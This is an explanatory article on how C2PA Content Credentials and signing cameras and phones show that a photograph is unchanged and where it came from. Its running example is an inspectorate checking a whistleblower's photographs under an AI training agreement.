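# Content credentials and signing cameras as proof that a recording is genuine

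## What is a signed recording, and why would anyone checking an AI agreement want one?

A signed recording is a photograph, video or sound file that carries a digital signature, which is a short piece of data that a camera, phone or program computes from the file using a secret number called a key. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the file has changed since it was signed, and which key signed it. The main open standard for such signatures comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and both the coalition and the standard are called C2PA. The standard defines signed records, known publicly as Content Credentials, of a file's provenance, meaning what made the file, when, and what happened to it afterwards, such as edits.

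Suppose that a group of governments has agreed to limit the training of very large AI models, and that developers must declare their data centers and biggest training runs to an inspectorate. An employee of one developer sends the inspectorate two photographs from inside a secured facility. One shows server racks in an undeclared hall, and the other shows a monitor displaying the progress of a training run above the agreed limit. The inspectorate can't assume the photographs are genuine, because an image generator can produce both from a typed description. Neither scene is hard to draw, since a rack hall is repetitive and a monitor is a flat rectangle of text and curves.

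Something similar happened in January 2026, with lower stakes. An anonymous Reddit user, posing as an engineer at a food delivery company, accused the company of scoring its drivers by how desperate they were for work. In Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit*, the journalist Casey Newton describes asking the user for proof and receiving a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge, then, the next day, an 18-page technical paper marked "Confidential" on every page. Both were fake, and the paper fooled Newton at first. Fortune (2026) reported that DoorDash's chief executive had publicly denounced the alleged practice before Platformer exposed the hoax.

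Newton's explanation of why the hoax nearly worked applies directly to the inspectorate. For most of Newton's career, such a paper would have looked credible because faking it would have taken so much work. A model can now write the paper in minutes and draw the badge in seconds, so that rough guarantee is gone. Checking still takes as long as it ever did, and an inspectorate that can visit only a few sites a year can't waste a visit on a prank or on evidence planted by a rival.

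The opposite worry, that real recordings will be dismissed as fake, is older. The human rights group WITNESS and the software developers of the Guardian Project began building their own trustworthy capture tools around 2011, partly because people kept dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false, as Gregory (2026) recalls in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* An accused developer could likewise claim that an honest employee's photographs were AI-generated and wait for someone to prove otherwise.

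### How a signature works

A picture of four pixels is enough to show the mechanism. Let their brightness values be 12, 200, 45 and 90.

The camera first uses a fixed public rule to compute a *hash*, a short number that is always the same for the same file. Suppose the file's four values are 12, 200, 45 and 90, and the rule is to multiply the first by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, add the results, divide by 33 and keep the remainder. The sum is 12 + 400 + 135 + 360 = 907, which leaves a remainder of 16, so the hash is 16.

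The camera also holds a *private key*, here the number 7, which never leaves it. The camera's maker publishes the matching *public key*, here the pair 3 and 33. To sign, the camera raises the hash to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The hash here is 16, and 16 to the 7th power is 268,435,456, which leaves a remainder of 25. This remainder is the *digital signature*, which the camera attaches to the picture.

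The inspector who receives the file hashes the picture again and gets 16. The inspector then raises the signature to the 3rd power (the 3 comes from the public key), which gives 15,625, and divides that by 33, which leaves a remainder of 16. The two results match, so the picture is the one that the holder of the private key signed.

If someone brightens the third pixel by one step, from 45 to 46, the sum becomes 910 and the hash becomes 19. The signature still unlocks to 16, so the check fails. The checker can't tell from the failure which pixel changed or whether the change mattered, because an invisible change in brightness and the removal of an entire rack give the same result. To pass the check, the forger would need a signature that unlocks to 19, and making one requires the private key.

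The toy version has two weaknesses. The first is its hash. A forger who raises the third pixel to 56 instead of 46 gets a hash of 16 again, so the altered picture passes. Cryptographers design real hash functions to prevent this. The output is a number of 70 digits or more, changing one bit of the file scrambles the whole number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash. The second weakness is the number 33, which is easy to factor into 3 and 11. Anyone who has those factors can work out the private key in a line of arithmetic. Real keys of this type use the product of two primes that are each hundreds of digits long. In an early design for a signing camera, the NASA engineer Gary Friedman estimated that recovering the primes from their product might take centuries on a supercomputer (Friedman 1993, *Digital Camera with Apparatus for Authentication of Images*).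 Other signature schemes rely on other problems that mathematicians believe to be hard.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards from NIST, the US standards institute. It is not publicly known whether the weaknesses affect any camera's signatures. An inspectorate might have to defend a photograph years after receiving it, so it has reason to care which algorithm the camera used.

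### Whose key is it?

So far the inspector has trusted the public key without verifying it. If the key arrives in the same message as the photographs, checking the signature doesn't show that they are genuine, because a forger can quickly create a new pair of keys, sign a generated picture with the private key and send the public key with it.

A *certificate* closes this gap. It is a small file that pairs a public key with a name, such as the maker and model of a camera. A third party, the *certificate authority*, examines the applicant and then signs the pairing with its own private key. The inspector's software already holds a *trust list* of the authorities whose certificates it accepts, along with their public keys. It uses the authority's public key to check the signature on the certificate, then uses the key in the certificate to check the signature on the picture.

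Web browsers establish the identity of websites in the same way, as C2PA (2025) points out in defending its design. But C2PA keeps its own trust list, introduced in January 2024, because it considers vouching for the origin of media a different job from vouching for a website. Friedman's earlier design did not need authorities for routine checks. The maker would publish a list of every valid public key and also print each camera's key on its nameplate. A forger's homemade key would fail the check because it was not on the maker's list.

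Either way, as well as checking the arithmetic, the inspector has to trust that the authority examined the applicant properly and that the maker kept the private key where only the camera can use it.

### Unchanged, from a known source, and true

When people ask whether a photograph is real, they usually run three questions together:

- Has the file changed since someone signed it?
- Which device or program made it?
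- Is what it shows true?

The hash and signature show very reliably whether a recording has changed since it was signed. The certificate shows where the recording came from, as reliably as the authority and the maker behind it. None of them shows whether the content is true. C2PA says explicitly that Content Credentials don't judge whether the information in them is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, agree in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a valid record doesn't prove the content true, and that how far to trust the content depends on how far one trusts the signer. Signers also include makers of AI image generators, who use Content Credentials to label their output, so a synthetic picture can have a valid signature and a record that identifies it as synthetic.

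Even if both of the employee's photographs are unchanged and come from a genuine camera, the racks might be empty cabinets, or they might stand in a hall that the developer *did* declare, in another city. But filling a hall with convincing cabinets is expensive, so the signature does force a liar to go to some trouble. The photograph of the monitor is much weaker evidence. Its signature shows that the camera recorded what was on the screen, but anyone with a laptop can put a chart on a screen, so most of the suspicion remains and now falls on the display instead of the picture.

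A photograph can also be accurate if it fails the signature check or was never signed. If the employee crops a colleague's face out of the rack photograph before sending it, the check against the camera's signature fails, even though the crop changes nothing about the racks.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "authentic", which has a narrow meaning in cryptography. Friedman (1994), in *The trustworthy digital camera*, defined authenticating a message as being sure that nobody has altered it or forged the sender's identity. In the 1993 design, Friedman had also conceded that people would always be able to lie with a photograph, through false perspectives and misleading captions. Camera advertising tends to be less careful, and a buyer who reads that a chip "ensures the picture's authenticity" could understandably take that as a promise about the scene.

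### Why not use the date stamp, or a deepfake detector?

Nearly every digital photograph already has information about its origin attached. Cameras write the model, the time, the exposure and sometimes the location into the file in a format called Exif. This *metadata* is unsigned, and Young and colleagues note that anyone can easily edit it. That makes it close to useless to the inspectorate, because someone could take an old photograph of racks from before the agreement took effect and change its date by a year, with no signature to reveal the edit. Content Credentials can hold the same facts inside the signed record, where an edit breaks the signature. The signature protects whatever the camera recorded, right or wrong, so if the camera's clock is wrong, the photograph gets a wrong date that nobody can later change undetected.

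In forensic analysis, an analyst or a detection program examines the finished file for traces of editing or generation. The result is a probability, and it can be inconclusive, as it was for the delivery hoax. The Verge, as quoted in Slashdot's *Viral Reddit Post About Food Delivery Apps Was an AI Scam*, ran the text of the original post through eight detectors and chatbots. Five judged it likely AI-generated, two judged it human, and ChatGPT was undecided. Image forensics uses different tools, but a developer's lawyers would exploit a split like that in any medium.

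Checking the fake badge gave a clearer result. Newton uploaded it to Gemini, which found SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google puts in images made with its own generators. That worked because the hoaxer happened to use Google's tool. If Gemini had found no watermark, Newton would have learned almost nothing, since many fakes are made with other tools.

Signing at capture instead produces positive evidence at the moment of recording, so nobody has to look for signs of fakery later, and a file either passes or fails the check. But someone has to plan for it. If the employee used an ordinary phone, a signature added the following week shows only that the file existed in that form when somebody signed it. Signing can also be combined with detection. Gregory reports that Apple's newest phones can sign an image in the camera sensor itself, and that Apple still runs a statistical fraud analysis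 on the sensor data as a second check.

### A short history of signed photography

The idea is older than most digital cameras. Friedman worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, and the 1993 patent application already describes a private key sealed in a chip, a hash, a signature and free software for checking. In that design, the camera also records the lens's focusing distance, to help catch people who photograph a doctored print at close range.

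Camera makers brought out something similar a decade later, for professional customers. The Information-Technology Promotion Agency, Japan, certified the verification system of Canon's EOS-1D Mark II in July 2004. Its *Certification Report* (2004) gives construction firms that document their progress as an example of users. The camera and a smart card in the buyer's verification kit each generated the same secret key, and the kit compared the codes they produced rather than checking a public-key signature. In such a scheme, the tool that checks a picture holds everything needed to forge one. The evaluators accepted this for an ordinary commercial product and assumed an attacker "who is not an expert". That assumption would be hard to justify for a party to an international agreement. Nikon (2006) followed with an Image Authentication feature on its D2Xs. Neither approach lasted as a standard,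 and Canon later warned in its *Service Notice* that retouched images could pass its check.

The next push came from two activist groups, WITNESS and the Guardian Project, which wanted every camera to have a "proof mode" that a witness could switch on. Their own app still exists under the name ProofMode. Software and media companies followed. In 2019 Adobe co-founded the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the technology. Microsoft, whose researchers had built a prototype for certifying news reports and video, helped found C2PA, which writes the standard. In 2022 Adobe announced that Leica had put the C2PA standard into a demonstration version of its M11 camera.

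The version for sale, the M11-P, came out on October 26, 2023 at $9,195. Leica's launch press release, *New* (2023), described it as the world's first camera to attach Content Credentials when a picture is taken. A special chipset in the camera stores certificates from the German Federal Printing Office, and the camera signs pictures once the photographer turns the function on in a menu. Google has since built C2PA into the camera of its Pixel phones. Apple announced sensor-level signing under its own scheme in September 2026. WITNESS and its partners had taken their idea to Apple around 2016 or 2017, but Gregory writes that they were too early.

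## How does a Content Credential tie a file to its signer?

A Content Credential has to protect the photograph of the racks and the record of its provenance together, and both have to fit inside an ordinary JPEG that any phone can open. C2PA (2026) explains how in version 2.3 of its technical specification, from January 2026. The image-provenance site imgkey lists version 2.4 as current, so some details may have changed.

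### The parts of a manifest

A camera that follows the standard first writes *assertions*, which are labelled statements about the file, such as the camera's model, the action that produced the picture, a thumbnail or a hash of the image. The camera then hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in a *claim*, which also names the device or program that created it. It signs the claim with its private key. The assertions, the claim and the *claim signature* together form a *manifest*, the technical name for a single Content Credential. With the signature, the camera includes its certificate and any others that link that certificate to an authority on the trust list.

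The signature directly covers only the claim, and hashes connect everything else to the claim. If a forger swaps in a different picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the assertion. If the forger changes the assertion to match, the assertion no longer matches the claim, and if the forger changes the claim too, the signature check fails.

The signer is the camera. In version 2.0 of its standard, C2PA introduced a trust list built around certificates for hardware and software, and removed the fields that identified people. The inspectorate can use a valid signature to learn what make of camera produced the file, but not who was holding the camera.

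A C2PA claim also separates the signer's own statements, which it lists as *created* assertions, from statements the signer only passes on, such as a caption the photographer types. Those go in an optional list of *gathered* assertions. The signature protects both lists from later changes, but the signer vouches only for the created assertions.

If a camera writes GPS coordinates into an ordinary Exif field and the hash covers that field, nobody can change the coordinates unnoticed, but under the standard the signer isn't responsible for their accuracy. If the camera puts them in a created assertion, the signer is vouching for them. An inspector using the coordinates to work out which hall a photograph shows would therefore have to check where in the file they are stored.

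### Hashing a file that contains its own manifest

In a JPEG, the manifest sits inside the file, ahead of the image data. The manifest has to contain the file's hash, but writing the hash there changes the file and therefore the hash.

The camera solves this problem by skipping the manifest when it hashes the file. In the four-pixel example from earlier, with values 12, 200, 45 and 90, the camera puts three empty slots in front of the picture for the manifest, so the file is now seven numbers long. It records an *exclusion range* ("start at position 0, skip 3") and applies the toy hash rule to the other four numbers, which gives 16 as before. It can then write 16 into one of the empty slots without changing the hash, because the slots aren't hashed.

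A real camera needs several passes because the manifest's size determines where the image data starts, and that size isn't fixed until the manifest is signed. The camera first writes a temporary manifest with padding for the signature (C2PA recommends 25 kilobytes), places it in the file and measures where it begins and ends. Then it fills in the exclusion range and the hash, signs the claim, and trims the padding so that the total size stays the same.

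A *hard binding* is a hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file. An ordinary manifest must have exactly one hard-binding assertion. For formats made of labelled segments, such as JPEG and PNG, C2PA prefers a variant that lists the segments in order and gives a hash for each one or each run of them. A *validator*, the tool that checks a manifest, rejects the file if it finds a segment that isn't on the list.

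Exclusion ranges can also cover ordinary metadata. A camera might leave the Exif block out of the hash so that someone could delete a location from it before publishing the picture without breaking the binding. But someone could also replace the location with a false one, and the hash would still match. C2PA therefore advises makers to include metadata in the hash where they can and to use a single exclusion range if possible. The validator must check that the range around the manifest contains only the manifest and padding, because an attacker might otherwise hide data there. It must also report any additional range, but as information rather than as a failure, so an inspector who reads only the final verdict could miss it.

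Viewers don't want to wait for a whole long video to load before the check begins, so the camera can divide the video into blocks, hash each block, and combine the hashes into a *Merkle tree*, which lets the player check one block at a time. The validator also checks that the blocks arrive in their original order. If the employee filmed a walk through the hall and someone later cut out the minute that showed a dated sign, the check would fail because of the gap, even though every remaining block was intact.

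A Content Credential can also use a looser link called a *soft binding*, which is either a watermark or a fingerprint computed from the content. A soft binding can match an altered copy to its manifest, but C2PA forbids using it in place of the hard binding.

### What an edit adds

Suppose the employee crops a colleague's face out of the photograph, this time with an editor that supports C2PA. The editor first validates the original and keeps the results. It copies the camera's manifest into the cropped file and adds a second manifest, with a new hard binding for the cropped picture and a record of the crop. The second manifest also contains an *ingredient* assertion, which identifies the original photograph as the parent of the new one and includes a hash of the camera's manifest. The editor signs the second manifest with its own key. If it had combined several pictures, it would have added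 an ingredient assertion for each.

The last manifest in the file is the *active manifest*, and a validator compares its hard binding with the picture. The inspector can still confirm that the camera signed the earlier manifest and that nobody has tampered with it. But the validator doesn't compare the camera's hash with the picture, because that hash covers the uncropped version, which is no longer in the file. The link between the cropped racks and the camera therefore depends on whether the editor checked the original properly and recorded the crop accurately. If an employee has kept the original and hands it over, the inspector no longer has to rely on the editor.

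Cropping may not be enough to protect the colleague, because the camera's manifest can include a thumbnail of the full picture. The editor can *redact* the thumbnail by deleting its assertion from that manifest. This doesn't break the camera's signature, since the signed claim contains only the thumbnail's hash and doesn't change. The editor has to list the deletion in its own claim, so the inspector can see that a thumbnail is missing but not what it showed. C2PA doesn't allow anyone to redact the record of actions or the hard binding.

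Someone could recover a short assertion, such as a location, by hashing every plausible set of coordinates until one matched the hash left behind in the claim. The camera can prevent this by mixing 16 or 32 random bytes into the assertion before hashing it.

Some changes to a credential don't alter the picture, such as a redaction on its own or a late time-stamp. The standard records these in an *update manifest*, which points back to its parent and has no hard binding of its own. The validator follows the chain back to the most recent manifest that has a hard binding.

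### Time-stamps, expiry and revocation

A signature made before its certificate expires should remain valid afterward. But the camera's clock can't prove when the signature was made, because anyone who gets hold of an old key can set a clock back.

A *trusted time-stamp* supplies the date from a service outside the camera, using an existing internet standard, RFC 3161. After signing the claim, the camera computes a hash from the signature and sends it to the time-stamping service. The service adds the current time, signs the hash and time together, and sends back the result, which the camera stores beside its own signature. The service never receives the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative compares the service to a notary.

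If the camera's certificate runs until June 30, 2027, and the rack photograph was time-stamped on November 10, 2026, the photograph will still pass an inspector's check in 2029, because the validator checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of the time-stamp. Without a time-stamp, the validator would use the date of the check and reject it. The time-stamp also remains valid after the time-stamping service's certificate expires, as long as that certificate was valid when the time-stamp was issued.

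A time-stamp shows only that the signature existed by a certain moment. The employee could have taken the picture hours or months earlier. The gap can be wide if the camera has no network connection, which may be normal inside a secured facility. Such a camera can record a "claimed time of signing" from its own clock, but the validator doesn't use that time to decide whether the certificate was valid. Someone can attach a trusted time-stamp later through an update manifest, but if the employee gets online three weeks after taking the picture, the trusted date will be three weeks late.

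A certificate authority can void a certificate before it expires in an emergency, such as the theft of a camera's key. This is called *revocation*. A validator can check for it by querying the authority over the internet. The camera can also send the query just before signing and store the authority's signed answer in the manifest. With that answer and a time-stamp, the validator can establish that the certificate was in good standing when the camera signed, even if the authority revokes it later. This protects honest photographs signed before the theft, but also any forgery that the thief signs and time-stamps before the authority finds out.

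The online query to check whether a certificate has been revoked is optional, because it can reveal to an observer which file someone is checking. An inspectorate keeping its source secret would have good reason to skip it. A validator that skips the query reports the omission as information. If a certificate provides no way to check for revocation, the validator must treat it as not revoked.

### The trust list and the two assurance levels

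C2PA keeps one trust list of authorities that certify cameras and software, and another of authorities that certify time-stamping services. It requires every validator to recognize the authorities on the first list, which can be extended for particular uses. A validator can also let its user keep a private list of individual certificates, which an inspectorate could use for cameras it has examined itself. Other people's validators would still report those cameras as untrusted, which would be awkward if the inspectorate had to show its evidence to a skeptical government.

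Older devices may use certificates issued under an earlier list, the ITL. C2PA intends eventually to end support for these certificates, partly to push makers toward version 2 of the standard.

C2PA uses the trust list to show which authorities it accepts, and runs a separate conformance program to assess how well a product, such as a camera, protects its key. A maker that applies has to describe its organization, the product and the systems the product relies on. It also has to document how the product generates and stores its keys, and what prevents misconfiguration, abuse and attack. The program assigns the product an *assurance level*, which the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* page defines as the degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behavior. A camera's intended behavior is presumably to sign what came through the lens,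 and not a file that someone has loaded into its memory.

The C2PA conformance program has two levels. According to *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, Level 1 gives the maker more freedom in how it handles keys and prevents fraudulent signing, though it still has to explain its methods. For Level 2, the maker has to show stricter controls, including protection built into hardware. The difference would matter to the inspectorate because its most likely forger has the camera in hand. An intruder who takes over a phone's operating system may be able to copy a key from ordinary storage, but a chip designed for the purpose signs with the key without releasing it. Both levels apply to the design of a product rather than to individual photographs, and a particular camera can still have a flaw that its maker didn't know about.

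### Checking the photograph of the racks

Here is a simplified manifest for the employee's uncropped photograph. The employee typed the caption on the camera's screen.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Capture (created assertion) | Taken with a camera; the model; 14:02 on November 10, 2026, by the camera's clock |
| Caption (gathered assertion) | "Hall 4, not declared" |
| Hard binding (created assertion) | Hash of the whole file except the 30,000 bytes that contain the manifest |
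| Claim | Hashes of the three assertions above, and the name of the camera |
| Claim signature | The camera's signature on the claim, its certificate, and the authority's answer that the certificate was in good standing |
| Time-stamp | 19:30 on November 10, 2026, from a service whose certificate leads to the time-stamping trust list |

C2PA lists the phases of validation in no particular order, except that the validator has to settle the time-stamp before it follows the certificate to the trust list. One workable sequence goes like this:

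1. The validator finds the manifest inside the JPEG and checks that the claim has all its required parts. This establishes that someone has put a correctly formatted record in the file, which a forger could do too.

2. It checks the time-stamp: the service's signature, the match with this particular claim signature, and the route from the service's certificate to the time-stamping trust list. The inspector now knows that the claim signature existed at 19:30 on November 10, but not yet whose it is.

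3. It follows the camera's certificate up to an authority on the trust list and confirms that the certificate was current on November 10. The certificate is genuine. But certificates aren't secret, and anyone can copy one out of a real photograph, so its presence doesn't show that the camera signed anything.

4. Using the public key in the certificate, the validator checks the signature on the claim. Only someone with the camera's private key could have made it. The claim is just a list of hashes, though, and the validator hasn't compared them with anything.

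5. It reads the stored answer about revocation and finds that the authority had not revoked the certificate at the time of signing. A stolen key would pass this check as well if nobody had reported the theft.

6. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the claim, and it looks for assertions that the claim doesn't list, which would be grounds for rejection. The capture details and the caption are now known to be the ones in the signed claim. The time of 14:02 still depends on the camera's clock, and "not declared" is still only the employee's word. And everything up to this point would pass if a forger had lifted the manifest from a real photograph and put it in a generated one.

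7. It hashes the JPEG, leaving out the exclusion range, and compares the result with the hard binding. A generated picture with a borrowed manifest fails here. A match means that the file, outside the exclusion range, is byte for byte the one that the camera signed. What is in the cabinets, and where they stand, is still unknown.

This photograph has no ingredients. If it did, the validator would also go through the earlier manifests, checking everything except their hard bindings.

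C2PA defines three grades of validation result. A manifest is "Well-Formed" if it follows the format. It is "Valid" if, in addition, its signature checks out, the dates are in order and nobody has revoked the certificate. It is "Trusted" only if the certificate also traces back to an authority that the validator accepts. A forger who sets up a private certificate authority can therefore produce a Valid manifest, although the validator will flag the signer as untrusted. The inspectorate needs to see "Trusted" before it treats the camera's name as evidence.

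### What C2PA promises

C2PA's fairly modest security claims are that a reader should be able to detect tampering, identify the signer and, with a time-stamp, repeat the check indefinitely. Under its guiding principles, C2PA checks only whether the assertions belong to the file, have the correct form and are free from tampering, not whether the provenance data is "good" or "bad". It leaves viewers to decide whether the assertions are true, using the signer's identity and anything else they know. An inspector who trusts the camera's maker has a reason to believe that the rack photograph was "taken with a camera", but the signature provides no comparable reason to believe the caption.

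"Indefinitely" is also true only if the algorithms remain secure. For signatures, version 2.3 allows RSA with keys of at least 2,048 bits and two families of elliptic-curve methods, ECDSA and Ed25519. None of these is a post-quantum method, so the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced might affect them. If one of them became doubtful, C2PA could deprecate it, so that cameras stopped using it but validators still accepted old signatures. C2PA could instead forbid the algorithm, which would make both new forgeries and old evidence useless. The list of deprecated algorithms in version 2.3 is empty.

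Some critics think even the modest claims are premature. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a white paper summarizing a longer technical study of the specifications, calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures, journalism or legal evidence. Accusing a government of breaking an agreement would surely be a high-stakes use too.

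## How do cameras and phones protect the signature at capture?

A validator can only detect changes made after the camera signs the file. If a forger gets a generated picture into the camera before it signs, the file passes every check. How far the inspectorate can rely on a signature therefore depends on what happens inside the camera before signing, and on who can interfere with that process.

### From light to a signed file

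A digital photograph goes through about six stages on the way to a signature, and false pixels can enter at any of them.

1. Light passes through the lens and falls on the sensor. Someone can hold a print or a screen in front of the lens, and no signature inside the camera prevents that.
2. The sensor, a grid of millions of light-sensitive cells, turns the light into numbers. It runs a small program of its own, called firmware, and anyone who alters the firmware may be able to alter the numbers.
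3. The numbers travel along a short electrical link to the main processor. If the processor doesn't check where they came from, another device can send it different ones.
4. The processor turns the raw numbers into a picture. Each cell sits behind a red, green or blue filter and measures only that color, so the processor has to estimate the other two from neighboring cells, a step called *demosaicing*. It also brightens the corners, which the lens leaves dark, and adjusts the contrast. Software that someone has tampered with could do far more than that.
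5. The operating system hands the picture to the camera app, which compresses it, usually into a JPEG. Whoever controls either program can swap in a different picture.
6. The app writes the manifest and has the private key sign the claim. A forger who can make the key sign on request can skip the first five stages.

Signing earlier leaves fewer chances to tamper, but stage 4 then changes the signed data. In the four-pixel example, the sensor reads 12, 200, 45 and 90, and the hash is 16. Suppose the sensor signs that hash, and the processor then doubles the first value to 24 because the shadows are too dark. The hash becomes 28 and the check fails, although nobody has done anything dishonest. The raw numbers would still pass, but they don't look like a photograph. Apple (2026) describes this dilemma in a paper on its own system, and writes that earlier industry systems signed only at the end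 of processing.

### An app on an ordinary device

The last point in the capture process at which a picture can be signed is in an app that receives the finished picture from the operating system. Jang (2025) points out in *Signing Right Away* that such an app can confirm only that it received certain pixels on a certain device and is now signing them. It can't verify that the pixels came from the camera, and Jang calls the result "garbage in, gospel out".

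A security chip can prevent a computer's owner from copying the signing key, but it does much less to stop an unauthorized program from using the key on the chip. Young and colleagues explain that on most computers the owner is also the administrator, and the operating system lets an administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. A forger doesn't need to steal the key if the chip signs whatever it receives.

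Suppose the employee saves a screenshot of the training run on a laptop and signs it with a program there, instead of photographing the monitor. The signature may be valid, but whoever administers the laptop could have made the program sign an invented chart. A malicious administrator can also change a validator's result before it appears on the screen, so the inspectorate should run its checks on its own machines and not accept a demonstration on someone else's.

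Young and colleagues contrast this with a service in a data center, whose administrators have a reason to run it honestly. That arrangement suits AI image generators, which can create and sign a picture in the same place. A camera has to be at the scene, in the hands of someone who may want to cheat.

One of their main findings is therefore that results can't reach high confidence when a "conventional offline device", such as a camera or recorder without connectivity, adds the provenance record. By high confidence they mean that a checker can establish with certainty, under defined conditions, where a file came from and what has happened to it since. Microsoft sells cloud services, so it benefits from the comparison, but the argument about administrators doesn't depend on who makes it. A bigger problem than the lack of a connection is that the device's owner controls the software and nobody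 else can confirm what it is doing.

For the same reason, Young and colleagues don't rule out every device that works offline. They call for a *secure enclave*, a protected area of the hardware that runs its own code out of reach of the main operating system. The enclave would have to hold the key and also write and sign the manifest. It would still sign whatever reached it, so a designer must also protect the path from the sensor and restrict which programs can use the enclave. Young and colleagues consider this especially hard on PCs, where it would mean rebuilding most applications.

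They also accept that going online is sometimes impossible or unwise, including in many high-risk situations, and that people then need to sign locally. For devices that sign this way, they recommend issuing certificates that reflect how secure each device is and showing the results in a way that doesn't invite too much trust.

### Cameras with an installed certificate

Leica, Sony, Nikon and Canon make cameras that support C2PA and sign the file after processing the picture. The Leica M11-P has its certificates built in, while Nikon and Sony have used online services that let owners load one later. Once a certificate is installed, the camera can sign offline.

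A dedicated camera is harder to subvert than a laptop in some ways, because its owner doesn't normally install programs on it and one manufacturer controls nearly everything between the sensor and the file. Young and colleagues distinguish cheap point-and-shoot cameras from the high-end models that news photographers use, which may include a secure chip or a protected zone. Only the high-end models come close to meeting the researchers' requirements.

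But a certificate describes the camera as it was when the certificate was installed. If the employee takes the rack photograph two years later, the certificate shows that the maker once vouched for this camera, but not that the camera still runs the maker's firmware or that the firmware does what the maker intended. Nikon suspended its service in September 2025 after a photographer obtained a valid signature on a false picture.

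Offline, such a camera also has only its own clock to go by, and the owner can usually set that from a menu.

### Google's Pixel 10

Phones are more promising. Young and colleagues call the problem "relatively tractable" on them because Android and iOS can protect an app from other apps and even from the phone's owner, and can detect when someone has removed the system's restrictions. Phones can also provide *device attestation*, a signed statement from the security hardware about the state of the device and the app asking for a key.

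Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain how Google uses attestation on the Pixel 10. Before the phone can sign a photograph, it needs a certificate, and it gets one roughly as follows:

1. As the phone starts up, its hardware builds a chain of trust from the moment the power comes on to the operating system.
2. The camera app asks for a new pair of keys. The Titan M2, a separate security chip, creates the pair and keeps the private key.
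3. The phone sends Google's certificate authority the public key with an attestation. The attestation shows that the phone is genuine, that it started a certified version of Android, how recently its software received security patches, which app made the request, and that the private key was created inside the chip.
4. The authority checks all this and issues the certificate.

Google's certificate authority can issue certificates without needing to identify the phone's owner. Each certificate signs only one picture, which makes it harder to link photographs to each other.

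A forger who writes a fake camera app fails at step 4, because the attestation identifies the app that asked for the key. A forger who generates a key on a laptop and claims that it came from a Pixel fails at the same step. Extracting the key from the Titan M2 chip would be very difficult. The chip is certified to AVA_VAN.5, the top grade of vulnerability testing in the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Testers at that grade assume a highly capable attacker.

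With this design, the Pixel Camera app reached Assurance Level 2, the higher of C2PA's two levels. Lynch and Hanna wrote in September 2025 that, among mobile apps, only those on Android could reach it. Google is not a neutral judge, because it makes the phone, the operating system and the app, and runs the certificate authority. But C2PA's conformance program, not Google alone, awards the level.

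The attestation also probably predates the picture. If each picture needs a new certificate and the phone can sign offline, the phone presumably fetches certificates in advance. Google's authority would then have checked the phone's condition when it issued the certificate, not when the employee took the picture. Lynch and Hanna caution that the security of any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system, and therefore on current security patches.

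They describe no equivalent check on what arrives from the sensor. The attestation covers the software that handles the picture from stage 4 onward, so it would not detect false data that entered through the link at stage 3. Google says it is working with C2PA on further assurance levels that would extend protection deeper into the hardware.

The Pixel 10 dates photographs with a built-in time-stamping service. The phone keeps a trusted clock in a secure environment, separate from the clock that the user can set, and corrects it regularly while online. The trusted clock keeps running offline, so the phone can still issue a signed time-stamp for each photograph as the user takes it.

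Suppose the employee's phone is offline from 8:50 to 19:30 and the employee takes the rack photograph at 14:02. A camera that relied on an outside service for trusted time could not get a timestamp for the photograph until 19:30. The Pixel can time-stamp it at 14:02, but only if the phone has stayed switched on since it went offline. If the battery runs out at noon, the phone loses the trusted time and has to go online again to recover it.

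The phone adds Content Credentials to every JPEG that Pixel Camera takes, with no special mode needed. Google justifies this by citing research showing that when only synthetic pictures carry labels, people wrongly assume that everything without a label is real. It would rather divide media into files that come with proof of how they were made and files that don't. This helps the inspectorate because an employee who took a photograph on impulse, and only later decided to report the hall, would still have a signed file.

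### Protecting the link from the sensor

Jang's *Signing Right Away* proposes a design for closing the gap at stage 3. In nearly all phones and cameras, the sensor sends its data to the processor over a standard link called MIPI CSI-2. In its usual form, the link neither encrypts the data nor proves where it came from. The processor treats whatever arrives as data from its own sensor, so if it receives a fabricated scene, even an uncompromised app with a well-protected key will sign it.

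In Jang's design, the sensor and the processor first prove their identities to each other and agree on a secret for the session. The sensor then encrypts each frame and adds a *message authentication code*, a tag computed from the frame and the secret. The processor recomputes the tag and rejects the frame if the tags don't match. Frames also have numbers, so nobody can record a genuine frame and resend it later.

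The four-pixel picture shows why the numbering matters. Suppose the shared secret is 5 and the tag is the picture's hash plus the secret times the frame number. The hash is 16, so the tag for frame 1 is 21. If someone sends the same picture and tag in place of frame 2, the processor calculates 16 + 10 = 26, which doesn't match 21, and rejects the picture. In this toy version, anyone who sees a picture and its tag can work out the secret, which a real code is designed to prevent.

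The picture then goes to a *trusted execution environment*, a type of secure enclave within the phone's main processor. The enclave decrypts the picture, converts it to a JPEG, and writes and signs a C2PA manifest before the ordinary operating system receives it. Jang also proposes that the manifest state that the sensor proved its identity and that the link was encrypted, so an inspector could tell the picture from one signed by an ordinary app.

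The MIPI Alliance, which maintains the standard for the link, has a similar scheme, mainly for cars, where a driver-assistance computer has to verify that its images come from the car's own cameras. But the MIPI scheme's protection ends at the processor, and nobody needs to prove to an outsider years later that the car's images are genuine. Jang's contribution is to join a protected link to a signed file.

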